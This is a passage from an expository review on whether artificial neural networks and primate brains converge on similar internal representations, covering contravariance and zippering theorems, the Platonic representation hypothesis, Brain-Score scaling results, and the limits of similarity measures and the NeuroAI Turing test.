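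## Why hard tasks may force similar internal structure

The examples so far of systems that give the same answers but differ internally involve linear networks, handwritten digits and single pictures. Recognising objects in photographs is much harder, and Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks may leave less room for different solutions. There are countless ways to tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer ways to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A brain and a network that can both do the harder task are therefore more likely to do it in similar ways, much as several lineages of swimming animals separately evolved fins. Cao and Yamins call this contravariance, because the set of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows.

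Task A can be called harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A then can't have more solutions than B, but its solutions could still differ greatly. Two systems that give the same output for every input, such as the two linear networks that differ by the matrix Q, will both pass or both fail any task, however hard it is. An argument that hard tasks force similar internal structure therefore needs further premises.

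Yamins and Nayebi (2026) supply such premises in *Contravariance Theory* and prove two sets of theorems from them. Their networks have few or no spare units, and the units are nonlinear, unlike those in the linear networks with Q.

### When matching layers means matching units

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The main one is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The other is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi compare the sums before this last step, using four definitions:

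- **Weak alignment**: a linear map and a shift turn network A's sums at a layer into network B's, for every input. The map must be reversible, so that it doesn't merge sums that differ.
- **Strong alignment**: each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same sum apart from a scaling factor.
- **Used unit**: for ReLU, a unit whose sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and whose output affects the next layer. Duplicates don't count separately.
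- **Difficulty, m**: the smallest number of used units in the layer with which a network of the given design can solve the task to a given accuracy.

Suppose that A and B are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers. The first theorem then guarantees that every used unit in the earlier layer of A has a counterpart in B. If A solves the task, it has at least m used units, so in a layer of d units

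aligned share ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% of the units have counterparts. If the task requires only 5, only 5% are guaranteed to have them, although more may match in practice.

The proof depends on what ReLU does to layers whose units don't match. Suppose A has two units with sums a and b, while B's have sums a + b and b, as in the altered linear network. The layers are weakly aligned, but ReLU treats them differently:

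| Input (a, b) | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

B now has the same activity for two inputs that A distinguishes, and no linear map can recover the difference.

A ReLU unit's output is flat when its sum is negative and rises when it is positive, so it has a kink at zero. A used unit passes its kink on to the next layer. A reversible linear map cannot create or remove kinks, so if the next layers are weakly aligned, the kinks in A and B must occur for the same inputs. Each kink occurs where one unit's sum is zero. Two units whose sums are zero for the same inputs must have proportional sums, which makes them counterparts. Softplus has no kinks, so its proof uses the curvature of each unit's output instead.

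Strongly aligned networks can still differ in which objects they represent as alike. A ReLU unit can be three times as active as its counterpart if the next layer weights it a third as much. In the example with the lizard, the leaf and the dog, this rescaling changed the odd one out. Extra copies of a unit can also change it. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that aligned networks can have arbitrarily different similarity matrices, and propose removing the redundant part before comparing them. They also suggest that the search for the right measure of similarity is "a bit moot", which seems too strong if the goal is to compare similarity judgements.

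Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version:

aligned share ≥ m/d − e² / (κ²d).

Here e combines the errors of weak alignment at the two layers, and κ is a constant that depends on the family of networks and on how closely units must match. (This κ is unrelated to error consistency.) With m = 80 and d = 100 as before, and e = 2, the guarantee is 64% if κ is 0.5. If κ is 0.2, the right-hand side is −20%, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is above zero but don't calculate it for any real network, so the approximate bound can't yet give a figure for a particular pair of models.

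### From the last layer back to the first

The first theorem assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two layers. The second, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer and works backwards:

1. At the last layer, a linear map and a shift turn A's sums into B's.
2. Each of those sums is a weighted total of the outputs of the layer before. The two networks therefore have two such totals that are equal for every input.
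3. If a layer is minimal, each unit leaves a mark on the total, such as a kink, that no other unit in the layer leaves. The other network must have a unit that leaves the same mark.
4. Matching the marks matches the units, so the earlier layer is strongly aligned.
5. The same argument then applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

The name comes from a 2025 experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues with networks similar to AlexNet, trained from different random starting points. At each layer, the networks were close to weak alignment before the nonlinearity and further apart after it, then came back together at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi's theory offers an explanation for this pattern, but they leave comparing their bounds with real networks to future work.

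Step 3 has exceptions. ReLU erases whatever a unit does while its sum is negative, so two units in a deep layer can have different negative sums and identical outputs. Yamins and Nayebi's conditions exclude some of these cases. They show that the rest require exact coincidences among the weights, so that a network with randomly chosen weights would have no chance of being one. (ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which also helped with the proofs, spent several hours finding one such case for softplus.)

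However, training doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open. This matters because training can favour solutions that, like the exceptions, random weights would have no chance of producing. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, for example, linear networks drifted towards rotations and reflections.

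The approximate version of zippering weakens with each step back. Let e be the error at the last layer, and suppose each step towards the input can multiply the error by up to L. Then k layers back,

aligned share ≥ 1 − e²L<sup>2k</sup> / ((1 − θ)²d),

where θ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely two units must match. With 100 units, a θ of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and an L of 2, the guarantee is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, there is no guarantee at all. These values are only an illustration, but many vision models have dozens of layers, so the bound is useful for them only if the error is tiny or hardly grows.

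### Whether real comparisons meet the conditions

The zippering theorem's condition on the last layer is far stronger than agreement on labels. Suppose one system gives a cat, a dog and a car scores of 5, 1 and 0 for an image, and another gives them 2, 1.9 and −3. Both answer "cat". Weak alignment requires a single linear map and shift that turns one system's scores into the other's on every image, including images outside the test. An experiment with sixteen icons records only the chosen category, and even those choices match imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply to this kind of comparison.

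The two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues came much closer to meeting this condition. They had the same layers and drew nearly the same picture, yet their internal structure was very different. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the pictures weren't exactly identical and nothing ensured that either network was minimal, but it shows that internal structure can differ greatly when those conditions aren't met.

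Minimality is the hardest condition to judge. In the zippering theorem, difficulty matters because a hard task leaves a network of a given size with few spare units. A larger network can solve the same task with units to spare, and modern vision models have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the number of parameters. A common vision transformer represents each image patch with only 768 numbers, which is modest given how many visual features it has to capture. They add that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that these models use the extra capacity.

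This makes it plausible that m/d is not tiny, but it doesn't replace measuring m/d. They suggest removing units, or retraining networks with narrower layers, to find out how many units a task needs. If a network kept its accuracy with half of the units in a layer, m/d for that layer would be at most 0.5.

Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal solutions in brains because they save energy. But a brain with no spare units would lose part of an ability with every cell that died. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that many biologists consider "degeneracy", where structurally different circuits can do the same job, a source of robustness. In that study, networks trained on a single task arrived at several different internal structures. Evolution may have had to trade energy savings against robustness, and we don't know what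 balance the visual system reached.

The proofs also assume that both networks alternate weighted sums with the same nonlinearity. The networks can differ in depth and width if their layers can be paired up. In a transformer, single units match only within the feedforward part of each block. In the attention part, which passes information between image patches, whole groups of weights called heads match instead. The main stream of activity between blocks is only weakly aligned. Standard vision transformers use a nonlinearity called GELU, and zippering has not yet been proved for it. Visual cortex fits the assumptions less well, because it has feedback connections and its neurons follow neither ReLU nor softplus exactly.

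Contravariance could still be roughly true where the theorems don't apply. In 2025, Ann Huang and colleagues tested something close to it with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) describes how they compared independently trained networks by their weights, their activity over time and the spread of their errors on new inputs. According to Yamins and Nayebi, harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar but their weights more different. This supports contravariance for representations. The weights can still differ because many sets of weights produce the same activity.

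*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for solutions that ordinary training misses, by penalising networks for resembling the standard ones. The penalised networks still solved the tasks, but shared with the standard networks only the activity needed for the output. They usually did worse under the conditions they had trained on, although one did moderately better in heavy noise. Similar solutions from ordinary training can therefore reflect the biases of the training method as well as the demands of the task. The tasks were simple, such as remembering the last signal on each of several channels, so we would expect alternatives under contravariance. Applying the same penalty to networks that recognise photographs would be a more telling test.

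Cao and Yamins also conclude that researchers should study the brain with difficult, natural tasks, because a simplified task can have solutions unrelated to the brain's. Yamins and Nayebi make the same recommendation. This approach can be combined with the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues call for, although those often use simple stimuli. Researchers can use a hard task to limit the set of candidate models, then use controlled images to tell the remaining candidates apart.

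### Agents that have to win the same bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming any particular type of network. His agents see only part of their environment, remember something about what they have seen, and bet on what will happen if they act in a certain way. An agent's regret is the gap between its success rate and the best possible rate, divided by the best possible rate.

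Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent that remembers the difference can win 90% of its bets. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories has to bet the same way both times, so it wins 50% on average. Its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. An agent with almost no regret must therefore keep the two histories apart in memory, provided the bets include this event.

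Nayebi also assumes that each agent is minimal, meaning that it remembers only distinctions that change a confident bet. Two such agents with vanishing regret on the same bets must sort histories into the same groups, so each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one state of the other.

This is a weak match, since any one-to-one relabelling counts. One agent might store cats and dogs as similar patterns while the other stores cats and cars as similar patterns. As with zippering, the result depends heavily on minimality. Without it, one agent could also remember the colour of every carpet it had seen and still have low regret.

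Nayebi also proves that even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them, because an agent that gives an event a 60% chance makes the same bet as one that gives it 90%. To recover the probabilities, he has the agent choose between the event and lotteries with different known odds. If it prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it puts the chance of the event somewhere in between. Similarly, graded confidence judgements about an image could reveal more of what a person or model represents than a single choice from a fixed list of sixteen labels.

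### Convergence between models trained on different tasks

Contravariance concerns systems that solve the same task. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

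One of their measures compares nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a photograph with its caption, it finds the ten closest items in the vision model and the ten closest in the language model, then counts how many appear on both lists. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarity matrices as a whole.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. There are two reasons:

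- **Width.** For two unrelated representations, the expected CKA score grows with the number of units divided by the number of items. With a fixed set of items, wider models therefore look more alike. The nearest-neighbour measure hardly has this problem. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, unrelated models share 1% of neighbours on average, whatever their width.
- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a high score by luck.

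Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the items in one model, so that photographs no longer went with their captions, and recalculating the score, with a new search for the best layer each time. They counted a real score only if it exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones. After this correction, CKA, which compares how close items are to each other, largely stopped rising with model size, but the models still increasingly agreed on which items were nearest neighbours.

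The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

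*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agree less about which items are neighbours as the number of items grows, while agreement between models of the same kind stays far more stable. In a small collection, a cat's nearest neighbours may be the other cats. In a very large one, they are cats that differ only in details that a caption may not mention. Vision and language models agreed about broad groups almost as well as two models of the same kind did, but they agreed less about the order within a group. Among recent language models, those that reasoned better no longer agreed more closely with vision models.

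Shared architecture can produce high similarity scores before models have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones, although the width effect may account for part of the untrained networks' high score. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This doesn't refute contravariance, which is about tasks that systems solve, but it shows that similarity on a hard task needn't come from a shared solution.

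*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring from shared statistics that models have captured the structure of reality. Models trained on photographs and captions that people chose to put online could converge on regularities in that material, including ones that reflect people's habits more than the world.

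The hypothesis can support claims about human vision only if people share the structure on which models converge. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore predicts that the factors that push models towards convergence, such as size and competence, should also make them more like brains. Similarity judgements offer a simple behavioural check of this, and the early results were discouraging. In the 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a network's size and ImageNet accuracy did little to predict its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, so models can become more alike, at least in their nearest neighbours, without becoming more like people.

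## Checking internal similarity directly

To test whether a particular model resembles the brain internally, which arguments about convergence can't settle, researchers show the same images to the model and to a monkey or a person, and compare the activity the images produce. They can then check whether the models that behave most like people also have the most brain-like activity. For several years, models that were better at recognising objects also had more brain-like activity, but this is no longer true among the most accurate models.

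### Behaviour and brain activity as models grow

Brain-Score, the benchmark that CORnet-S once led, combines neural and behavioural tests. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used five of them:

| Test | Images | What the model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 315 textures | responses of 205 neurons |
| V4 and IT | 2,560 pictures of objects | signals from 256 electrodes |
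| Behaviour | 240 pictures of objects | which objects primates confuse |

V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex) are successive stages of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. For each neuron or electrode, a linear fit to 90% of the images predicts the response to the other 10%. All scores are fractions of the highest possible score. Brain-Score adds a grey border to the distorted images of Geirhos and colleagues, so a model's behavioural score there can differ from its score on the original test.

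Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 models, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. With the amount of training computation C in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations, the scores followed these curves:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C<sup>−0.06</sup>

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C<sup>−0.16</sup>.

By these formulas, going from 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations raises the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54, but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The neural score can never pass 0.48. The behavioural score approaches 1, but reaching even 0.9 would take about 10<sup>32</sup> operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

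The behavioural score rose closely with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but error consistency (κ) often doesn't. The claim that behaviour keeps improving with scale therefore depends on how researchers measure behaviour. Some convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores before any training, when they couldn't recognise anything, so part of a neural score comes from the architecture alone.

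In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) later found the same plateau in eight datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of recording from people. They also trained models on the brain recordings. For a small vision transformer, this raised the average neural score only from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered accuracy on photographs from 78.3% to 76.9%.

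The amount of brain data used to fit the predictions affected the neural score most. Multiplying the number of images by a given factor raised the score by about the same amount each time. The score therefore depends on both the model and the number of images used for fitting, so scores from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report a decline instead of a plateau in how well networks predict Brain-Score's recordings from IT. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best ones explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate networks predicted the responses less well.

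An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), suggests a reason. The researchers compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys that fixated on many different points in each image, which let them map the parts of the image that excited each neuron. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-matching units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

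The decline is less certain than the plateau. Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the neurons came from areas chosen for their response to faces. The networks were ready-made and differed in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and colleagues compared models under more controlled conditions and found that the more accurate ones still had slightly higher neural scores, though with diminishing returns.

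However, a measure that combines behaviour and brain activity, which Qian and colleagues call decision variable correlation, supports the decline. To compare two observers on cats and dogs, they find the direction in each observer's activity that best separates the two categories. An image's position along that direction shows how cat-like or dog-like it is for that observer. They correlate the positions of the same images in the two observers. This allows them to compare observers who recognise every cat and so have no errors to compare, because those observers may still differ in which cats are closest to being dogs.

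The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, but averaged only 0.29 between a monkey and each of 43 networks. The monkey-network correlation tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.70 across networks). Larger training sets and training against adversarial changes didn't raise it.

### Testing the measures on known networks

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a model recovery test like the one that Avitan and Golan later used for similarity judgements, with a known network in place of the brain:

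1. Choose one of six architectures as the "brain", and record 3,000 units from one of its layers.
2. Take all six architectures as candidates. The one that matches the "brain" starts from different random weights, except in one case where it is an exact copy.
3. Score each candidate, using linear prediction or centred kernel alignment (CKA).
4. Check whether the matching architecture wins.

With linear prediction, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not all. For some layers of ResNet-18, a feedforward network, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher who treated ResNet-18 as an unknown brain could have concluded that it contained feedback loops. With CKA, the correct architecture always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin.

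These conditions were unrealistically easy, since the recordings had no noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates. Han and colleagues then removed that architecture and asked only whether the "brain" was a convolutional network or a transformer. For seven layers of ResNet-34 and seven layers of a large vision transformer, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the convolutional and transformer candidates.

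Natural photographs and pictures of objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise, the kind Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2.

AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from different random weights. This suggests that its score on the monkey recordings is close to the highest that linear prediction can give, even to a model with the right design, so a high score does not show that monkey visual cortex has the same design as AlexNet.

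### Similar matrices from different features

Similarity matrices have a different weakness, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Two systems that use different features can still have similar matrices if those features are correlated in the images tested.

For example, suppose that every image has two features, which we can plot as a point. System 1 treats two images as alike if their points are close together. System 2 ignores distance and treats them as alike if they lie in the same direction from the origin, which it measures by the cosine:

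| Pair of images | Distance (system 1) | Cosine (system 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (4, 1) and bicycle (1, 4) | 4.24 | 0.47 |
| Dog (1, 1) and airplane (4, 4) | 4.24 | 1 |

If all the birds are near (4, 1) and all the bicycles near (1, 4), both systems group the birds together and the bicycles together, so their matrices are highly correlated. The correlation disappears with dogs and airplanes, because system 1 separates them and system 2 can't distinguish them. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a "mimic effect", and the change in correlation from one set of images to another a "modulation effect".

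They also found both effects with real brain recordings, and they argue that the way common image sets are organised into categories makes misleading matches plausible. A high score from a single set of images is therefore only weak evidence. A match is much stronger evidence if it holds after researchers break the link between features, for instance by choosing airplanes that resemble birds in outline.

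A single similarity score can also hide large differences in the dimensions behind it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity matrices of people and VGG-16. But when the paper breaks each matrix down into separate dimensions, only a few match closely (up to 0.80), and others differ clearly in meaning.

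The opposite worry is that the measures mostly reflect what all vision systems share. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that simple features can dominate a network's activity even when complex ones matter just as much for its answers. Two systems could score as highly similar because they share the simple features. This might explain why such different architectures have nearly equal neural scores.

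Linear prediction and similarity matrices also ignore rotations of the activity pattern, so they can't show whether individual units respond to the same things as individual neurons. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) tried a rotation-sensitive measure in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*. The measure breaks activity into a small number of components, such as one for faces and one for food, and counts two images as alike if the same component responds most to both.

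The human brain has separate pathways for recognising objects, guiding actions, and perceiving motion and social situations. By the standard measures, networks trained on photographs match all three well, which is surprising because the pathways do different jobs. By the new measure, the networks match the object pathway clearly better than the other two, as we would expect after training on photographs of objects. This suggests that the standard measures miss real differences.

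### Other brains as the standard

Even a sound measure needs a reference point. Researchers usually compare a neural score with the highest score that noise in the recordings would allow. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues propose comparing it with how well one brain matches another. A model passes their test if the difference between model and brain is no greater than the difference between two brains:

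1. Choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of individuals.
3. Calculate the distance between the model and each individual.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution, and check that the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

A model of the whole organism has to pass this test for both its behaviour and its internal activity. They call matching behaviour necessary because two systems that give different answers must differ in at least one step between image and answer, but they don't consider it sufficient. A model of a single brain region can be useful without passing the behavioural part.

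A network's score depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. Networks that explain only about half of the variation in IT's responses still match a monkey about 90% as well as another monkey does, because one monkey's recorded neurons don't predict another's very well either. Feather, Khosla and colleagues conclude that the standard IT dataset can barely separate networks from brains any more. But Qian and colleagues applied a measure that concentrates on the differences between categories to recordings from the same experiment, and found that networks matched monkeys only half as well as monkeys matched each other.

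A model can pass a test of internal similarity with one measure and fail with another. Feather, Khosla and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because it gives researchers no single measure to optimise for. They recommend using the strictest measure that suits the question. Otherwise, a researcher could pick a lenient measure and report that the model passed.

Small samples also make the test easier to pass, because step 4 treats the lack of a significant difference as a success. With three monkeys, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A two-sided rank test on six numbers can't give a p-value below 0.1, so the model can't fail that part however much it differs from the monkeys, and the result depends entirely on the comparison of averages. Feather, Khosla and colleagues reply that this leniency is a limitation of the data, and that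 recording more neurons and showing more images can reduce it.

As with error consistency, a model can match individuals better than they match each other if its activity resembles that of an average brain.

### Models that tie for the top

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues applied this standard to 47 models, using brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The best-scoring models belonged to the V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from unlabelled videos. But for many brain regions, very different models were statistically tied with the top scorer, including versions of CLIP and a network trained to infer a scene's three-dimensional layout.

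The best models reached or exceeded the match between two people's brains in almost every region when researchers used linear prediction, but not when they used similarity matrices. The comparison also depends on the reference. Instead of comparing pairs of people, researchers can average nine people's activity and compare the average with the tenth person's. This gives a substantially higher reference because averaging removes much of the noise.

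To break the ties, they looked at how each region relates to the others. They took the activity of one person's V1 and measured how well it matched V1, V2, V4 and other regions in a second person. The resulting profile was stable across people and different for each region. A model layer that resembles V1 should have V1's profile, which means that it should match higher regions less well. Suppose that two models tie on V1:

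| | Match with V1 | Match with V4 | Match with a higher region | Correlation with the brain's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.57 |

Model B contains the information needed to match V1, so it is useful for predicting V1. But it also contains much information that V1 lacks, which makes it a poor model of how V1 works.

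People's profiles were more similar to each other than to any real model's. The V-JEPA models, which had led the ordinary ranking, had profiles unlike the brain's for most regions. Requiring a good profile as well as a good score left far fewer candidates for most regions.

The profiles are a stricter test, but they consist of the same similarity scores, so features that happen to occur together in the videos could still make the results misleading. They also don't show what a region's activity does for recognition.

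### Comparing the parts of an image that matter

A neural score doesn't directly show which cues a model uses. Linsley, Feng and Serre describe a more direct comparison. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlight the parts of a photograph that would best help a virtual student recognise the object. Researchers also calculate how much the model's decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. Each procedure gives a map of the image, and the researchers correlate the two.

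As with the IT recordings, agreement rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models relied more on backgrounds, and sometimes on watermarks or printed labels. Because a watermark can identify an object only by accident, this reliance is evidence that a model and a person use different strategies, even if they give the same answer.

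The maps aren't quite equivalent. People marked what they thought was important, which may differ from what they use in a glance, although the marked areas did help other people recognise the objects. The model's map shows its sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from how much its accuracy would drop if a whole region were removed. Two observers can also use different features of the same region, such as the outline of an ear and its fur. Covering the same regions for both observers and comparing the drop in accuracy would fix the first two problems. Changing the outline and the fur separately would help with the third.

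In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also used the human maps to train six networks to classify photographs while keeping their own maps close to people's. In both monkeys, these networks predicted the activity of IT neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Making the networks' maps more human-like therefore also made the networks more brain-like, which is stronger evidence of a connection than a correlation across ready-made models. The result also shows that the architecture of current networks isn't the main obstacle to making them more brain-like.

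*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether people can understand a model's internal features. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, a vision transformer trained on labels scored 86. Four newer models of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80.

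Accuracy on other tasks didn't explain the differences. Models whose similarity judgements matched people's at the level of broad categories did tend to have more understandable features, which links behaviour to internal structure. But the study included only six models, and people may understand a feature that their own visual system doesn't use.

### Intervening on the inside

Like linear probes, the measures of brain activity described so far can show that a layer and a brain region carry similar information, but not that either system uses that information to recognise anything. Testing this requires changing the activity in a system and observing what happens to its answers.

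The easiest way to change neural activity is to change the image. Researchers have used networks to design images that strongly activate chosen neurons in an animal's brain. These experiments are a demanding test of whether a model can predict what excites a neuron, but they don't test what effects the neuron's activity then has.

To test whether two similar representations have the same role, researchers would have to disturb matching parts of both systems. Suppose that a patch of a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex and a group of units in a network both respond to faces. When researchers silence the patch, the monkey confuses faces but still recognises cars, whereas the network recognises faces as well as before when they silence its units. The network therefore represents faces in those units but does not rely on them to recognise faces. No similarity score could have shown this.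 If the network had instead made the same mistakes as the monkey, this would be evidence that the two representations have the same role.

The hard part is deciding which units match the patch. A linear fit usually predicts each neuron from a mixture of many units, so there may be no single group to silence. Researchers could instead remove the mixture that best predicts the patch, but the result would then depend on the fit, which has the problems that Han and colleagues found. The model or the brain might also have a backup route that hides the effect of silencing. In people, such experiments are mostly limited to patients with brain damage and to mild stimulation from outside the skull, which affects a much larger area than a few chosen neurons.
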